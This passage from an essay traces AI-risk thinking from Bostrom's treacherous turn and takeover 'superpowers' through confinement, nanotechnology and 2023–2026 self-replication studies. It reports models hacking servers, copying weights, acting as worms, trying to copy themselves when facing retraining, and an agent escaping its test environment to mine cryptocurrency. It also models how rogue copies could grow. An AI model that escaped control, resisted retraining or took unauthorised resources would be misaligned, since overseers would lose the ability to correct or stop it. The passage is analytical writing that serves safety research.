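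Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results skeptically. They had left out blank answers, although some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. They also mentioned unpacking bias, which is people's tendency to give a higher total when someone lists the possibilities separately, and the availability heuristic, which is judging an event likely because it comes easily to mind. People attending a conference on catastrophes would have been especially prone to the second. The report plots the individual answers but doesn't give the number of respondents. The 19% reflects the guesses of one self-selected group and is very weak evidence about the actual chance of extinction.

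Participants also disagreed about what to do. Some wanted governments to avoid funding nanotechnology, AI and the enhancement of human thinking. Others wanted crash programmes to develop these technologies, so that the right people would have them first and could use them against other dangers.

### Asilomar again

AI researchers held their own inquiry at about the same time. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008. Its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a location chosen to recall the biologists' conference of 1975.

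In an interim report that August, the panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of human control over AI. It wanted researchers to reassure the public that such outcomes were unlikely. It also recommended more research into how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce surprises. The panel discussed nearer-term problems too, such as legal responsibility and the criminal use of AI.

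The two Asilomar meetings had little in common apart from the location. Unlike the biologists, the AI researchers had no dangerous system to contain and no paused experiments to restart, so they wrote no containment rules. Their scepticism was also about machines that did not exist, so their experience building weaker ones gave it only modest support. The recommendation to study how systems behave was sound whether or not the sceptics were right.

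### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about goals to a large audience. Nanotechnology, which had topped his list in 2002, now appeared mainly as a tool an AI might use.

He built the book on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If so, a very intelligent machine might not discover morality and follow it, as Yudkowsky had once hoped it would. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, develops Omohundro's argument that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, including surviving and acquiring resources.

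The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it can't show that a dangerous goal is likely. The likelihood depends on how developers build the machine. A critic can accept the thesis and still think that people who try to give an AI decent goals will usually succeed.

Bostrom also listed six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. Self-replication is not one of them. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, adds that an AI with one narrow skill might use it to gain others. For example, an AI that is good at AI research could build itself social skills.

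Bostrom described a problem with testing AI that doesn't arise with replicators, which he called the treacherous turn. An AI with bad goals might behave well while it is weak so that people trust it and give it more freedom, then act on its goals once nobody can stop it. The Asilomar biologists could trust their tests because bacteria don't change their behavior to pass them. If an AI knows it is being tested, a good result may not show that its goals are good.

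### Institutes, funders and their critics

By 2014 AI risk had its own arguments, its own book and at least one institute devoted to it, but it had not separated entirely from the other technologies in Joy's trio. *Global Catastrophic Risks* covered all three, but put AI among risks from unintended consequences, next to climate change and physics experiments, and put biotechnology and nanotechnology among risks from hostile acts.

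New organisations also covered both AI and biotechnology. Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the software millionaire Jaan Tallinn launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, and Tallinn was among the founders of the Future of Life Institute in 2014. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that the institute began with a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. It also totals the grants made by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became one of the field's largest funders. By December 2021 the foundation had given $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for work on global catastrophic risks. Cremer and Kemp give no separate figure for nanotechnology. Funders were still grouping two of Joy's three technologies, but nanotechnology, which had frightened people most in 2000, had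 largely dropped out.

Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre, so they were criticising their own field. They argued that its dominant approach used "arbitrary categorisations of risk" and rested on unusual moral beliefs, including transhumanism, which values moving beyond human biology, and the view that the best future is the one with the most total happiness. They also argued that Bostrom's definition of existential risk reflects these beliefs, because it counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as a catastrophe. Under that definition, a billion years of fair, sustainable life without much new technology would belong in the same category as extinction by nuclear war.

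They doubted that many people would agree, and pointed out that transhumanists were a narrow group. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Alternatives had also received little attention. By May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers on existential risk together had 1,046 citations, compared with 24 for a paper that proposed analysing catastrophes by how vulnerable and exposed people are.

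Beard and Torres explain how such beliefs could shape the list of dangers. Transhumanists hoped that gene editing would halt ageing, that molecular factories would create abundance and that superintelligence would do nearly everything else. The same technologies frightened them, because anything powerful enough to bring about their utopia could destroy the world in the process. They discussed these technologies so often that they were bound to notice the dangers they posed before other dangers.

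This historical account is convincing and fits the Extropians' email list very well, but it doesn't show that the list of dangers was wrong. People often discover real dangers in the things they care about most, and a virus engineered to kill is just as deadly if a transhumanist thought of it. Rees and Posner, who were not transhumanists, worried about many of the same things, but they came to the subject after Joy had publicised it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

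Humanity's long survival is another reason to concentrate on new technologies, and it has nothing to do with posthumans. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99^3000, or about one in 12 trillion. The natural risk is almost certainly much lower than that 1%, although the argument is somewhat weaker because only survivors can make this calculation. Nobody has a comparable record for engineered viruses or superintelligent machines. But nuclear arsenals and man-made climate change are new too, so the argument can't justify giving AI twice as much money as biosecurity. Funders would need specific evidence about each danger to do that.

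Beard and Torres have another complaint about lists, which applies whether or not transhumanists wrote them. A list organised by cause encourages people to study each disaster as a chain of events from a trigger to mass death, and to look for a link to break. This works well for an asteroid, but much less well when a pandemic, a war and a failed harvest make one another worse. Some researchers have therefore begun to classify catastrophes by the systems that fail, such as food supply, and by how the failure spreads. Under that scheme, an engineered virus and a natural one would be close together, since both spread from person to person and create much the same emergency for hospitals. The single AI at the drug company would go elsewhere, probably with corrupt regulators.

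## Confinement and nanotechnology in arguments about superintelligence, 2002 to 2026

People who came to treat AI as a separate danger kept two ideas from the years when they had grouped it with nanotechnology. One was confinement, which means keeping a dangerous thing from acting on the outside world. The other was molecular nanotechnology, which they now saw more as something a superintelligence might invent and use than as a danger comparable to AI.

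### Sealed laboratories and isolated computers

The sealed laboratory Drexler described in 1986 was a poor model for confining a superintelligence, because a superintelligence could do harm through the same answers that made it useful. Narrowing an AI's output makes it safer but also less useful, whereas engineers can thicken a laboratory's walls without making the experiments inside less informative.

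Suppose an AI's keepers allow it to say only yes or no. Ten such answers carry at most ten bits, enough for 1,024 different messages but too few to make an argument or hide a design. A page of prose carries thousands of bits and could do either. The rule therefore leaves the AI little opportunity to persuade, but it could still lie about whether a drug is safe, and a single false yes could kill many people. Keepers are better off when they can check an answer without trusting its source. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof no matter who wrote it, but nobody has a similar test for a plan to reform a country's banks.

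Vinge argued in 1993 that a fast-thinking prisoner would eventually talk its way out. Beginning in 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in conversations with volunteers who played its keepers. Some of them agreed to release it, though a handful of private games can show only that some people are persuadable. Vinge's prisoner had to learn about its captors through a narrow channel, whereas today's language models know a good deal about people before their first conversation because they train on enormous amounts of human writing.

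Information could also escape the sealed laboratory. If a researcher inside worked out how to build a dangerous replicator, anyone outside who had the instructions and an assembler could build it too. Sealing the laboratory was therefore enough only while nobody outside could turn instructions into objects. This is already possible in biology, where commercial laboratories make DNA and proteins to order from sequences that customers send them.

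Isolation is still practical for some work, such as testing a new model on computers with no outside connection or analysing data while people check the results. It is not practical for AI agents, which browse the web, run software and send messages for their users, because disconnecting them would remove most of what customers pay for. Developers instead restrict which accounts and files an agent can use, record what it does, and require a person's approval for some actions. These measures can prevent a lot of damage, but they depend on someone anticipating which permissions are dangerous.

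### Drexler's alternative to a confined mind

Drexler came to think that people were wrong to picture advanced AI as a single mind that they would have to confine. In a London talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) argued that people had formed their ideas about advanced AI when real systems were rudimentary, so they had extrapolated from human thinking. Drexler (2019) developed the argument in a report with the same title for the Future of Humanity Institute. He objected that studies of superintelligence usually assumed a rational agent pursuing a goal, a model that began as an idealised picture of human decision-makers.

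Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead. Many systems would each perform a limited task, such as proposing a design, testing it or looking for faults in it. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including AI research, without any of them having a long-term goal. This extends his 1986 idea that AI could design things without being able to deal with people.

Drexler's AI services proposal also resembles the factories that he and Phoenix proposed in 2004 in place of free-living replicators. Much of an AI service's confinement comes from the limits of its task, because a system that checks one drawing and then stops has little reason to escape.

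Drexler has continued this argument in a series of essays, *AI Prospects*. "AI Safety Without Trusting AI", from January 2025, says people can use systems smarter than themselves without having to trust them. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of two years of the essays, calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and says people can steer superintelligent abilities through structured workflows. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by a longtime admirer, calls a "deep rejection of anthropomorphism" one of the cornerstones of his work.

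Drexler's argument is much stronger as a proposal than as a forecast. In his 2023 retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he thought his abstract model fitted AI development quite well, although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". Since then companies have put great effort into agents that pursue a task for hours with little supervision, which customers like because supervision takes time. Drexler may still be right that services would do the same work more safely, but somebody would have to persuade or compel developers to build services instead of agents. The Foresight Guidelines faced the same difficulty with nanotechnology.

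### Nanotechnology as an AI's tool

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how an AI that began with only an internet connection might acquire physical tools. It would design proteins, order them from ordinary laboratories, and get an unsuspecting person to combine them. The proteins would form a crude molecular machine that could build better ones, until the AI no longer needed human industry. He imagined that this might take about a week once a fast enough intelligence could predict how proteins fold.

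The AI company DeepMind largely solved that prediction problem in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, and Yudkowsky later cited this against critics who had wrongly doubted that even a superintelligence could do it. But AlphaFold did not lead to self-replicating nanomachines, because knowing a protein's shape is far from enough to design a working machine out of proteins. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's scenario, since AlphaFold was not the general intelligence he had in mind, but it does suggest that protein folding was only one of several obstacles.

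Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put nanotechnology at the end of a longer sequence, in which the AI improves itself, prepares in secret, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Molecular manufacturing was one example of what it might use in this last stage, and Bostrom expected that a superintelligence could think of something more effective.

In "AGI Ruin", a 2022 essay listing reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote of "diamondoid bacteria" that would spread through the atmosphere and attack people everywhere at once. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, found no use of the phrase before a 2021 post by Yudkowsky. A reader's comment on the article quotes an older version of the scenario that Yudkowsky called a "concrete illustration". In 2022 he presented it as a lower bound on what a superintelligence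 could do. This is a stronger claim because it requires the scenario to be achievable, not just to help readers picture the kind of thing that might happen.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left nanotechnology out of the main argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they argue from biology that it is possible. Algae are already solar-powered factories about a micron wide that can copy themselves in less than a day. Algae evolved through small changes, nearly all of which had to be useful immediately, so evolution did not reach designs that an engineer could reach by changing many things at once. Aircraft, for instance, carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could make similar improvements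 on cells. But they say this guess "isn't critical" to their case, and the takeover story in their book does not use it.

### Chemistry and the present state of the technology

Many chemists and physicists doubt that anyone could build these machines. In *Grey goo is unlikely* (2023), the blogger bhauth argues that almost every proposed improvement on living cells is either impossible or something cells already do. Without water, the tiny parts inside a nanomachine would stick together. Adding carbon to diamond requires a near-perfect vacuum, which a machine couldn't maintain while taking in raw materials. A machine with a diamond shell also couldn't open its shell to reproduce, because nothing removes carbon atoms from diamond at low temperatures. The flexible molecules that control reactions shake too much at room temperature for a rigid arm to place them accurately. A nanomachine would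 therefore need most of the chemistry of a living cell, and its mechanical arms would add nothing.

This expands Smalley's argument that precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme in water. It is persuasive about a small machine operating in the open, but less so about Drexler's factories, where large equipment could maintain the vacuum and supply purified chemicals. One commenter also objected that bhauth had set the wrong standard. Industry could use slow, expensive dry machines to make things that biology can't, and leave rapid copying to engineered cells. Ordinary pathogens show that a replicator can be dangerous without outperforming every living thing.

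The best evidence about feasibility comes from people who tried to develop the technology. In the early 2000s Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to build diamond structures by placing atoms mechanically. Its members hoped to have the basic techniques by 2023 and to sell working factories by 2030. Titotal's article examines one of their simulations, in which a tool was meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool usually took the pair with it when it pulled away, and the better of the two designs failed four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation by the group, the tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

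Only one team of experimenters joined the project. Its leader, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had begun as a critic, gave up the work on diamond after ten months. Only one group anywhere had imaged the relevant surface clearly, so his team could not have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. They switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s, and its website, *What is a Nanofactory?*, describes the nanofactory as "proposed".

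Drexler and others now usually call the goal atomically precise manufacturing. Related research has made more progress. Scientists can fold DNA into chosen shapes, move single atoms with microscope tips, and make molecules that work as simple motors. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, took such results as a sign that the full technology may be feasible, though it did not exist. They thought it would probably benefit society overall, mostly by helping the environment, but judged its effect on AI to be negative.

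In 2015, according to Open Philanthropy, Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous form of the technology might be possible within a decade if researchers agreed on a path and had substantial funding. That decade has passed, and no one has built a nanofactory. Titotal guessed in 2023 that one would take at least another sixty years at the existing rate of research, if it ever came. AI can now do far more of the theoretical work than it could in 2023, so that estimate may be too long. But Moriarty's problem was experimental, and better theory would not have given him an image of the surface.

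### Waiting for experiments

Most of the dispute about an AI inventing nanotechnology is really about experiments. Another page of the supplement, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, illustrates the problem with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the journey to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip becomes only 2.5 times as fast. In general,

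overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

where *f* is the share of the time that can be accelerated and *s* is how much faster that part becomes.

Suppose a research programme would take people thirty years, with 27 spent thinking and three spent waiting for results. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast, a figure Yudkowsky and Soares use, would finish the thinking in about a day but still wait three years. To finish in a few months, it would also have to cut the waiting by a factor of ten.

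Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could spend less time waiting for experiments by getting more out of existing data, running many tests at once, and building equipment that gives faster results. They point out that Einstein's general relativity already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, so good thinkers didn't have to wait for the 1919 eclipse observations to confirm it. They also cite the Human Genome Project, whose researchers kept finding ways around delays and finished two years early.

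These examples support a more modest conclusion. The genome project still took thirteen years. General relativity makes exact predictions about planets, but astronomers had been measuring planets for centuries, and nobody has comparable data on how a diamond surface behaves under a microscopic tool. Moriarty's team already knew the relevant laws of physics. A cleverer planner might have saved ten months by choosing silicon from the start, but it would still have had to deal with whatever problems arose with silicon.

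Titotal lists more mundane delays, such as ordering parts, preparing samples, repairing equipment and tracing contamination. An automated laboratory could do much of this work, but somebody would first have to build it with ordinary technology. Titotal thinks people would have a good chance of noticing and stopping an AI that attempted all this. A commenter replied that an AI able to work undetected could wait months or years. That is true, but a longer project gives people more chances to discover it.

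The economist Robin Hanson had raised a related objection in 2008, in a debate later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). His example was Douglas Engelbart, who realised in the early 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, yet it lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that an AI's improvements would feed back into the AI much more strongly than Engelbart's tools did into his team, since a mouse did not make the engineers any cleverer. This is a good answer about design, especially since an AI running as many copies could be a large community of builders, but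 it is weaker about manufacturing, where many of the small insights come from handling materials.

Manufacturing takes time even after the invention works. Yudkowsky and Soares say that factories like Drexler's could double in number every hour. Growing from one kilogram of equipment to a million tonnes takes about 30 doublings, or 30 hours at that rate. The same growth would take two and a half years if the factories doubled every month, and 30 years if they doubled every year, as a very fast-growing robot industry might.

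In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also correct Freitas's estimates of how quickly replicators could consume the biosphere. They note that he assumed heavy shielding because Drexler had cautiously supposed that one radiation hit would disable a machine. They suggest that the true minimum could be anywhere from three hours to thirty days, but they don't show how they got this range. The lower end would require machines far more efficient than Freitas expected, since the Earth would still have to get rid of the heat.

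### If molecular nanotechnology is impossible

Some people who worried about AI wanted to drop nanotechnology from their arguments long before 2025. A materials scientist argued in *For FAI* (2013) that mentioning it made the case for AI risk less believable to physicists. An AI takeover using nanomachines can't be more probable than an AI takeover by any means, and the scientist thought a superhuman AI could take over by manipulating people and rigging elections. bhauth, who considers grey goo not worth worrying about, also accepts that a superintelligence might have other ways to take control.

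Titotal's readers argued about whether people should worry less about superintelligence if nanotechnology were dropped from the argument. One imagined a passenger who keeps warning that the ship's boilers will explode and, when an engineer shows that they are sound, says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. Another reader replied that the passenger's real theory was sabotage, and that the boilers were only an example of what a saboteur might do.

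Both readers have a point, and the arithmetic shows when each is right. If *n* is the chance that a hostile superintelligence could succeed with nanotechnology and *r* is the chance that it could succeed in some other way, and the two are independent, its overall chance is

1 − (1 − *n*) × (1 − *r*)

With *n* at 50% and *r* at 90%, removing nanotechnology lowers the total only from 95% to 90%. With *r* at 20%, it lowers the total from 60% to 20%. The reply that "other routes would do" is therefore good only if there are separate reasons to think those routes would work. The chances are also probably not independent. If nanotechnology fails because clever planning can't replace years of laboratory work, other plans that depend on unfamiliar technology become less likely to work too. Plans that depend on persuasion, stolen money or breaking into computers would hardly be affected.

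The argument about goals does not depend on nanotechnology. A system with the wrong goal could still have reasons to resist being switched off, and it could deceive its operators. It could also do enormous harm with existing technology, including engineered pathogens.

The idea that an AI could quickly do without people depends on nanotechnology or something equally fast. Computers need electricity, spare parts and new chips, which today take millions of workers to supply. An AI that killed everyone before it had robots to replace them would soon lose its power supply. If replacing human workers takes decades, people have more time to notice what is happening, and the AI has a strong reason to keep them alive in the meantime. The claim that a lead of a few months would be decisive also becomes much weaker, since rival governments and AI systems would have time to respond.

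Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes a way to make this disagreement more precise. Researchers would choose a specific technology, state what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and estimate how long it would need. For nanotechnology, they would have to say how many experiments remain and how quickly each could be run. Neither side has done this in much detail.

A slow takeover could still succeed. If companies hand factories, power stations and laboratories over to machines because the machines do the work better, an AI could get its industrial base without inventing anything in secret. This scenario is much closer to what Moravec and Kaczynski described than to grey goo. It might take decades, but the extra time would help only if people used it to keep some control over the machines they had come to depend on.

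## Copying by AI systems, 2023 to 2026

Even if an AI needed decades to replace the world's factories, it could still copy itself onto existing computers. In 2000 Joy had called runaway copying on networks a nuisance and reserved his alarm for physical replicators. By 2017 that view was hard to defend even for ordinary worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers without human help. The WannaCry worm disrupted Britain's National Health Service that year, and another worm, NotPetya, did more than $10 billion of damage (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether AI systems can spread in the same way.

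### The parts of autonomous replication

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to set up and sustain running copies of itself without human help. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025, divides it into four parts:

1. Getting computing power, or the money to pay for it
2. Getting hold of the model's weights
3. Setting up a running copy on a new machine
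4. Keeping that copy running and out of human control

Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model acquires in training. Anyone with the file containing them and suitable hardware can run the model. The file corresponds to the description in von Neumann's scheme, since an agent can copy it without interpreting it. If a developer has published the weights, as with "open-weight" models, the agent can download them. To copy Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, it would have to get a guarded file out of the company's servers.

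A program that copies itself has to find a computer that somebody else has made, whereas Drexler's assembler would have built its copies from the chemicals around it. Most of the difficulty for a program therefore lies in the first and fourth parts.

### Early tests

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, made one of the earliest attempts to measure this. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents by connecting language models to tools, then gave them 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to unfamiliar problems. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers warned that this gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

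In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed the "red line" of self-replication. A critical reply, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, reports success rates of 50% for one open-weight model and 90% for another, neither among the strongest available. It also mentions gaps in the statistics and notes that the models made their running copies on a separate filesystem, which is just another area of storage. A model that does this has managed the third part of autonomous replication, but it hasn't had to find a computer, pay for one, or keep anyone from switching it off.

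The team extended the work to thirty models from eight families in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). Each model worked in a loop, planning a step, issuing a command and reading the result until it finished. One fairly small model succeeded 70% of the time, again with direct access to the target machine. The test was easy, as critics said, but it was useful to learn that weak models could pass it. By early 2025, language models could routinely copy files and start a program, as system administrators do.

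*RepliBench* was much broader, testing five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The models could rent machines from cloud companies and handle cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but they failed banks' identity checks and struggled to set up lasting copies. Some reported finishing tasks they had not started, and some refused after identifying the environment as a simulation, so the scores may understate what they could do.

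The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. It was further from full replication than this suggests, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. Replication also requires its steps to work in sequence. If any failure ends the attempt, ten steps that each work 90% of the time will all work only about 35% of the time. The AI Security Institute therefore claimed only that a model that fails the separate tasks probably can't replicate, not that a model that passes them can. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) still uses this method, estimating a model's ability to replicate by combining its success rates on separate tasks, such as finding its own files and copying them to another machine.

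*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compared the Fudan study with RepliBench and concluded that their results conflict, and that neither shows an AI could sustain replication against realistic obstacles. This is a fair reading of both studies, but they tested models from early 2025 or before, and other researchers had since begun to combine the parts of replication.

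### Breaking in and copying

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), from a group called Palisade, tested whether an agent could break into a computer and run a copy of a model there. They put the agent and a set of model weights on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable website on another. They then prompted the agent to break into the second machine, transfer the weights and supporting software, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

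The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the largest of the Qwen models instead. These are the main results, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

| Model | What it copied | Runs | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 16% |
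| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 33% |

Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring ability, but it changes some of the numbers considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its 82 runs and produced a working copy in only 12. It tied with Qwen3.6-27B, but the smaller Qwen model had an easier task, with a smaller file to move and a need for one high-end chip instead of two.

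An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the new element was the speed of improvement. Much of the improvement came at the end of the process. Opus 4.5 broke in every time and usually moved the weights, but only 6 of the 26 copies it started responded, compared with 29 of 34 for Opus 4.6. When success requires every step, improving the weakest one can raise the overall rate quickly. Companies have released several stronger models since, so the table probably understates what the best models can do now.

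In the longest trial, Qwen3.6-27B began on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, with each copy attacking the next machine. This single demonstration took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the opening prompt. In repeated tests of the larger Qwen model, success fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. A copy can keep trying, but at 6% it would need to try about 17 machines on average to replace itself once, and somebody could notice any of the failed attempts.

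The targets were also easy, because each had one simple flaw and no other defences, and the agent knew its address. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, because few servers on the open internet have the graphics processors (GPUs) that large models need.

In a test closer to a real network, Guan and colleagues released an AI-driven worm among 33 isolated machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, all seeded with common weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20 machines and reached as many as seven generations. It worked out an attack for each target, unlike WannaCry, which a patch could stop because it carried a fixed set of attacks. The new worm also used three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended.

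The twenty infected machines held fewer than twenty copies of the model, because small devices can't run one. The worm's copies on those devices sent their queries to an infected machine with a GPU. This resembles Merkle's broadcast architecture, except that the worm can have many servers and adds another whenever it captures a suitable machine.

### Television boxes

Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined whether a replicator could run without GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android television boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each, and none had enough memory to hold the model alone. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that this setup ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a thousand-token answer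 would take about 43 minutes.

In another experiment, they planted a worm on one of eight simulated Android devices and tasked it with spreading to the other seven. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got a working model onto all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't complete the full sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

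Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the prompts had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) also points out, in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*, that GLM-5.2 ran on an outside server throughout and installed a different, much smaller model on the devices. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, including its weights. By that definition, neither GLM-5.2 nor Claude Opus 4.6 replicated itself, but the Qwen models in Palisade's tests did.

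Kurtzer is right that the tests did not show a small model spreading by itself, and Anthropic agreed that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". His point about the missing login is weaker, because 林 reports that some cheap television boxes leave the factory with the same kind of opening and that criminals have already used it to install malicious software. A better reason for doubt is the quality of the models such hardware can run. When Saxton put a model with one billion weights on the small computer that controls his lights, the model tried to switch on a garage light that doesn't exist.

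As of December 2026, openly available models can break into a poorly secured computer, copy themselves onto it and start the copy running, provided the hardware is suitable. None of these experiments showed an AI finding its own targets on the open internet, covering its own expenses, or surviving for months while people tried to remove it.

### Instructions and inclinations

The 2026 experimenters all told their agents to spread. Evidence on whether an AI would do so without instructions is more limited. Earlier experimenters found that some models tried to copy their weights elsewhere when told they would be replaced. In one test, more than half of the models attempted to replicate under operational pressure. Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared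 with 0.5% without those documents. Omohundro predicted this behaviour. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a test in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services an agent is running.

These situations were designed to provoke copying. Success on the simplified replication tasks tracked in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. One case falls between instructed and provoked behaviour. Live Science reports that scientists linked to Alibaba described an experimental agent that escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, which would be a way of acquiring resources. Robert Wiblin, discussing later METR work on unauthorised AI deployments inside AI companies, suggests that training makes models very aggressive about completing tasks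 by any available means.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic first treated it as a threshold that triggered stricter safeguards, then only as a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from that set of thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. This is partly reasonable, because the harm a copy can do depends on its other abilities. But the companies lowered its priority during the years when the scores were rising fastest, and copies would also make a harmful system hard to switch off.

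### The growth of a population of copies

In 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication. Air and colleagues summarise it as autonomous agents acquiring resources and evading shutdown. The population's growth rate would depend on how the agents got their hardware.

Suppose that the copies pay for it. Each earns *r* dollars an hour and costs *c* dollars an hour to run, and each new copy needs a one-off payment of *K* dollars for equipment and accounts. If all the profit goes into new copies, a population that starts at *N*₀ will after *t* hours be

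*N* = *N*₀ × e^((*r* − *c*) × *t* / *K*)

and it will double every *K* × ln 2 / (*r* − *c*) hours. As an illustration with invented figures, take an income of $12 an hour, a running cost of $10 and a set-up cost of $7,200. The doubling time is 7,200 × 0.693 / 2, or about 2,500 hours, which is 104 days. Going from one copy to a million takes 20 doublings, or nearly six years.

This is Freitas's law of growth for nanomachines, with *K* / (*r* − *c*) in place of his τ. Here that quantity is 3,600 hours, about 130,000 times the 100 seconds he thought reasonable. Nearly all the time goes into earning the money. The largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests is about 119 gigabytes, and a fast connection can transfer it in a quarter of an hour.

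Growth therefore depends heavily on the profit margin. If income falls to $11, the doubling time rises to 208 days. At $10 growth stops, and below that the copies can't pay their bills and start to shut down. Income probably would fall, because the copies would compete for work with one another and with honest businesses that run the same open-weight models without having to hide or fake an identity. Such competition tends to push prices down towards costs. Fraud might pay better, but it gives victims and police a reason to look for the culprit.

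Renting machines would cut the set-up cost. Air and colleagues put the rent of a GPU that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour. If a new copy cost only $100 to set up and still made $2 an hour, the number of copies would double about every 35 hours until they ran short of paying work or of cloud companies willing to rent to them. The 104-day figure is an illustration and shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

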